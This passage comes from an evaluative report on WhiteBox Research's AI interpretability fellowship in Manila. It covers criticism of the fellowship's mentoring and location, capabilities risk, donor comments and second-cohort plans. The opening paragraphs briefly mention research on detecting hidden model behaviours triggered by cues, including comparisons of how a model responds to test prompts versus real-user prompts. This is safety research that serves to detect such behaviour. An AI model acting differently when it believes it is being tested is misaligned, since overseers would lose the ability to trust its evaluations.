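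By that standard, the two fellows picked a reasonable tool for half their project. Someone who suspects a hidden behaviour but doesn't know the cue needs unexpected hypotheses, which a sparse autoencoder may supply. Once the cue and the behaviour are known, a probe or a steering vector is probably the better way to detect or suppress them. The fellows could hardly have known this in June 2024, when Nanda's team was still working it out.

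The change reduces the value of answers to the problem list more than the value of practicing on it. The team had chosen the list for practice, and finding a neuron that favors "have" would not have made an AI system safe. The basic skill also carries over. Miller and Neo compared a model's activity on an apple prompt and a lemon prompt, and Anthropic's researchers made the same kind of comparison with prompts about tests and real users.

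The list gives less practice in the skills Nanda now stresses, which are choosing a problem that matters and checking a technique against a simpler one. It is also no longer the obvious place to look for open questions. Sharkey, Nanda and many others wrote the survey that a machine learning journal published in September 2025. A new cohort could still spend its first few weeks on the easier problems from the 200-item list, then spend the research phase on a safety task where fellows can measure whether their method beats a linear probe.

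## Outside criticism, the team's lessons and its planned changes

Most of the outside criticism of the fellowship came before it began. Two people commented at length on WhiteBox Research's first proposal in mid-2023, about half a year before the first session. Gaurav Yadav had done community building for at least a year and had seen Tan's work in that field. Renan Araujo had spent a year and a half on Condor Camp, a talent search in Brazil, and gave the fellowship its first $12,000. Both were mostly favourable. Yadav, who warned that the comment was written quickly, expected the team to carry out its plans if funded. Searches of LessWrong found no comments about the cohort.

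### Mentoring and the team's inexperience

Yadav and Araujo were both concerned about mentoring. Yadav saw only one person on the team with formal mentorship or experience in mechanistic interpretability, and doubted that one person could guide 10 to 15 people and catch their mistakes early. Araujo expected finding experienced mentors to be the main challenge. The team had never run a similar programme, and some of the people it had approached, including Neel Nanda, had not yet replied.

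In its reply to Yadav, written mainly by Urzo, the team conceded part of the point. It expected to manage the training phase but thought it would need help with the research phase, so it promised to find a research adviser. The adviser would advise Urzo and Tahimic, who would advise the fellows. The team also cited Urzo's experience with large classes, but a teacher already knows the answers to the exercises, and supervising research requires noticing when an experiment cannot answer the question it was meant to answer. The arrangement would also have kept the most experienced person from advising the fellows directly.

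The team did not follow this plan. Tahimic left during the training phase, and the team recruited three outside mentors to meet fellows directly, which was close to what Yadav had suggested. Two of the ten people in the research phase were interning at Apart Research, which left eight for the three mentors. The team had asked each mentor to take one or two fellows, so the mentors could cover at most six unless someone volunteered for more.

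Araujo also worried that a junior team might not be able to run an organisation or follow through on its plans. The team handled the practical work well, filling the cohort, running the training, moving ten people into research and raising money for a second round. Its own research is harder to assess. In 2023 the founders said that Urzo and Tahimic would publish interpretability projects and try to place in a hackathon before the cohort did. The July 2024 proposal listed no project or placing by either of them. The only staff placing it listed was Reynoso's first place in a hackathon that May, in a team that included a fellow.

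### Research sprints and neglected problems

Yadav thought, with only 45% confidence, that research sprints might suit small tasks but that rushing was a poor way to learn. Urzo answered that the team wanted fellows to explore a question quickly and did not care how fast they wrote papers.

Both points are reasonable. A beginner who runs ten small experiments in a day soon finds out which ideas fail, but may not stop to understand why. The cohort did not resolve the question, because the research phase gave each of six fellows up to three months for a single problem. The weekend hackathons were the closest thing to sprints, and the only public results found came from them. Short deadlines may have helped the fellows finish something, but that doesn't show how much they learned.

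Yadav was also 60% sure that interpretability was already slightly saturated, and so disagreed with the founders' description of it as highly neglected. The team's reply did not address this. But the founders had applied the phrase to the problems on Nanda's list, and there is evidence for both views. Few of those problems had any work listed in mid-2023, but by early 2024 new funders and employers had entered the field as a whole.

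A problem can be neglected because few researchers think it is worth solving. The founders partly allowed for this in 2023, when they wrote that the problems were not necessarily of the utmost importance. They wanted to use the problems to measure whether the group could produce research that others could build on. That would require the fellows to publish their work, and no write-up from the research phase has been found.

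### Whether Manila was the right place

Yadav saw some value in a new hub but wondered whether aspiring researchers would gain more by visiting Berkeley. Araujo worried that the team would not find enough talented people and that the money would do more good near an existing hub. Urzo replied that many potential researchers in Southeast Asia could not easily visit or move to Berkeley. Araujo also mentioned visa restrictions, and thought a trial would be worth funding just to learn from it because funders had tried too few programmes outside the main hubs.

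The cohort largely answered the worry about talent. Fifty-three people applied for a demanding part-time course, and those the team admitted included a medallist from an international programming contest.

The question of cost remains open. A funder would need to compare the cost of producing one working researcher in Manila and in Berkeley, and nobody can work out the Manila figure without knowing what the fellows went on to do. The lack of this information also weakens Araujo's argument for a trial, since other organisers can learn from a trial only if they can see how it turned out.

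### The risk of advancing AI capabilities

Araujo called mechanistic interpretability "quite dual-use". Understanding how a model works may help people make it safer, but it may also help them make it more powerful, which is the aim of capabilities research. Araujo feared that the region's first programme of this kind might encourage capabilities work more than safety work, but expected it to make little difference because AI was already so popular.

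The founders had listed this risk among the ways the project could fail. They thought it was small because they expected the arguments for safety to eventually persuade people suited to alignment research, if the team discussed their concerns openly and patiently. Under the founders' rules, they would not support anyone who wanted a non-safety role at a leading AI lab or wanted to do explicit capabilities research. They would also enforce a policy on infohazards (information that could cause harm if it spread) and remove repeat offenders from the programme.

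WhiteBox Research gave a slightly looser answer in July 2024, saying it would not support roles and projects that it considered harmful, such as capabilities jobs at leading labs. The 2023 rule excluded even an office job at such a lab, but the new one might not. WhiteBox did not mention the infohazard policy this time.

Rules like these apply only to the team, and a graduate could still take a capabilities job a year later, so the answer depends mainly on persuasion. Persuasion is a weak safeguard because the skills the team taught are useful even to people who never accept the safety arguments. No fellow is known to have gone into capabilities work, but this is not very reassuring because so little is known about where the fellows went.

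### What donors wrote in 2024

The next outside comments came around August 2024, as the research phase was ending. Manifund was running EA Community Choice, which gave participants money to donate to projects. Two participants who shared $600 gave WhiteBox $10, their smallest donation, and published brief notes on their choices. One found the proposal well thought out, partly because it had different plans for different budgets. The other liked the stated probabilities and considered Southeast Asia good value for money, but wanted the team to have more real-world experience, much the same concern Araujo had raised a year earlier.

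Kyle Reynoso, who was on WhiteBox's staff, gave $300 through the same scheme, the second-largest of the appeal's 14 donations. He wrote that his jobs there had "counterfactually" led him to spend considerable time on technical AI safety research. His view of the fellowship is not independent, because WhiteBox employed him and the team spent the appeal's proceeds on staff salaries.

The comment is believable as an account of Reynoso's own career, though, since he later became an interpretability researcher at Pivotal Research. Reynoso, who taught the cohort, is the clearest known example of someone moving into research after working with it. The comment also fits one of Araujo's reasons for making the grant, which was that the members of an inexperienced team would learn by running the programme and could later guide others.

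### The lessons the team stated

The team stated only one specific lesson about teaching in its public updates. Four weeks into the training, Tan warned that teaching beginners the prerequisites might delay interpretability itself until the research phase.

Later events support that prediction. The team says participants learned to use the TransformerLens library at the hackathon that closed the training phase, so some may have started their research projects with little more than a weekend's practice on their main tool. A fellow with 10 to 15 hours a week could easily have spent the first few weeks of the research phase getting used to it.

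In July the team wrote that the training had gone well overall and that it had "learned a lot" about how to improve it. It did not list the lessons, but some of its plans suggest what they were. For the first cohort, the team had turned down some applicants with more machine learning experience. For the second, it hoped to attract students and young professionals with such experience, as well as olympiad contestants and students at leading universities. The team did not call this a correction, but it would have been a sensible one, because people who already know the prerequisites can start on interpretability sooner.

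By July, the team intended to use outside mentors again, but it did not write that its original mentoring plan had been a mistake.

### The plan for the second cohort

The team planned to run the second cohort from about October 2024 to March 2025. It wanted at least 12 people to finish the training and 10 to finish the research phase. The first cohort had lost three people by the start of its research phase, so the new target left little room for dropouts unless the team admitted more people.

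Most of the planned changes were meant to help fellows learn faster or find a next step. The team was improving its exercises and automating their checking so that fellows would get feedback sooner. In a programming exercise, a fellow might write a function that computes one step of a language model, and a test could compare its output with the correct numbers within seconds. Quick feedback suits a course built on mastery learning. Automatic tests are less useful for research, where a mentor has to judge whether an experiment supports an explanation.

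Staff study was already under way, with Urzo and Reynoso putting considerable time into interpretability so that they could guide fellows better. The other changes were mostly about what happened after the course, and evidence that the team carried them out is thin:

| Plan in July 2024 | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|
| Improve the exercises and check them automatically | None found |
| Bring in outside mentors again | None found |
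| Have staff study interpretability | Reynoso later became a researcher in the field |
| Help fellows apply for further opportunities, and possibly steer some into SPAR | None found |
| Offer past and current fellows office space | The team had rented an office until May 2025, but no record of fellows using it was found |
| Hold more talks and discussion events | One public talk, with 36 people attending |
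| Possibly train some fellows in evaluations | None found |
| Open a later round to all of Southeast Asia | Indirect signs only |

The team said it might move into evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave, because demand for this work was high. The move would have suited the fellows, as four had won a prize for an evaluation project and two were interning on another.

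The plan for a regional round shrank within three months. In April 2024 Tan described a full-time programme of one to two months, starting around June 2025. By July the idea was to fly people to Manila for a full-time bootcamp of two to four weeks, which that month's budget did not cover. A bootcamp would be cheaper and easier to attend but would leave much less time for research.

### What became of the plans

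The second cohort went ahead on the smaller budget, which was meant to pay for 2.75 FTE, only 0.25 more than the team had in July. Tan's final reports mention progress "so far" in the second cohort, and the team prepared an introductory document for it, the *WhiteBox AI Interpretability Fellowship Primer (Cohort 2)*. No published figures were found for how many people joined or finished, so the team's targets for that cohort cannot be checked.

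The team also continued its outreach. WhiteBox Research's *Reflections on AI safety and governance research* announced a talk by Ayrton San Joaquin, a Filipino research analyst who was helping to write AI safety standards to support the European Union's AI Act. The talk took place on 23 October, probably in 2024, and drew 36 people, compared with about 27 at the online discussion before the first cohort. It may have drawn more people because its subject was broader than interpretability.

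WhiteBox may later have worked beyond the Philippines. Reynoso's biography for *Intro to AI Safety Talk* describes him as having mentored WhiteBox fellows "in the Philippines and across APAC" (the Asia-Pacific region). The first cohort met in person in Manila, so the wider mentoring probably came later. The organisation's stated aim also changed. In 2024 it wanted to build an AI safety community in Southeast Asia, while an undated donation page describes its aim as developing researchers "in Asia". Some kind of regional programme therefore seems likely, but this evidence does not show whether it was the planned bootcamp.

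The same biography lists WhiteBox as a previous job, so the team has since lost Reynoso as well as Tahimic. Any small training programme whose teachers are learning the subject as they go faces this problem, because teachers who get better at research can more easily leave for research posts. WhiteBox also had few people who could take over the teaching.

AI safety training in Manila has continued under another organisation. AI Safety Diliman, based at the University of the Philippines Diliman, planned to hold a public presentation on 24 May 2026 of projects from the first cohort of its AI Governance Accelerator, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance at AI Safety Diliman demo* (2026). The projects covered AI's effects on public debate, work, law and government in the Philippines. The organisation has personal links to WhiteBox through Reynoso,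 who has spoken at one of its events and is a former hackathon teammate of its president, Lexley Villasis.

WhiteBox's founders argued that Filipinos could join an international research field from a cheaper city. AI Safety Diliman makes a different case for local work. It asks how the Philippines should govern the AI systems it imports. Unlike interpretability research, this question gives people a reason to work in Manila even if they could afford to move to Berkeley.
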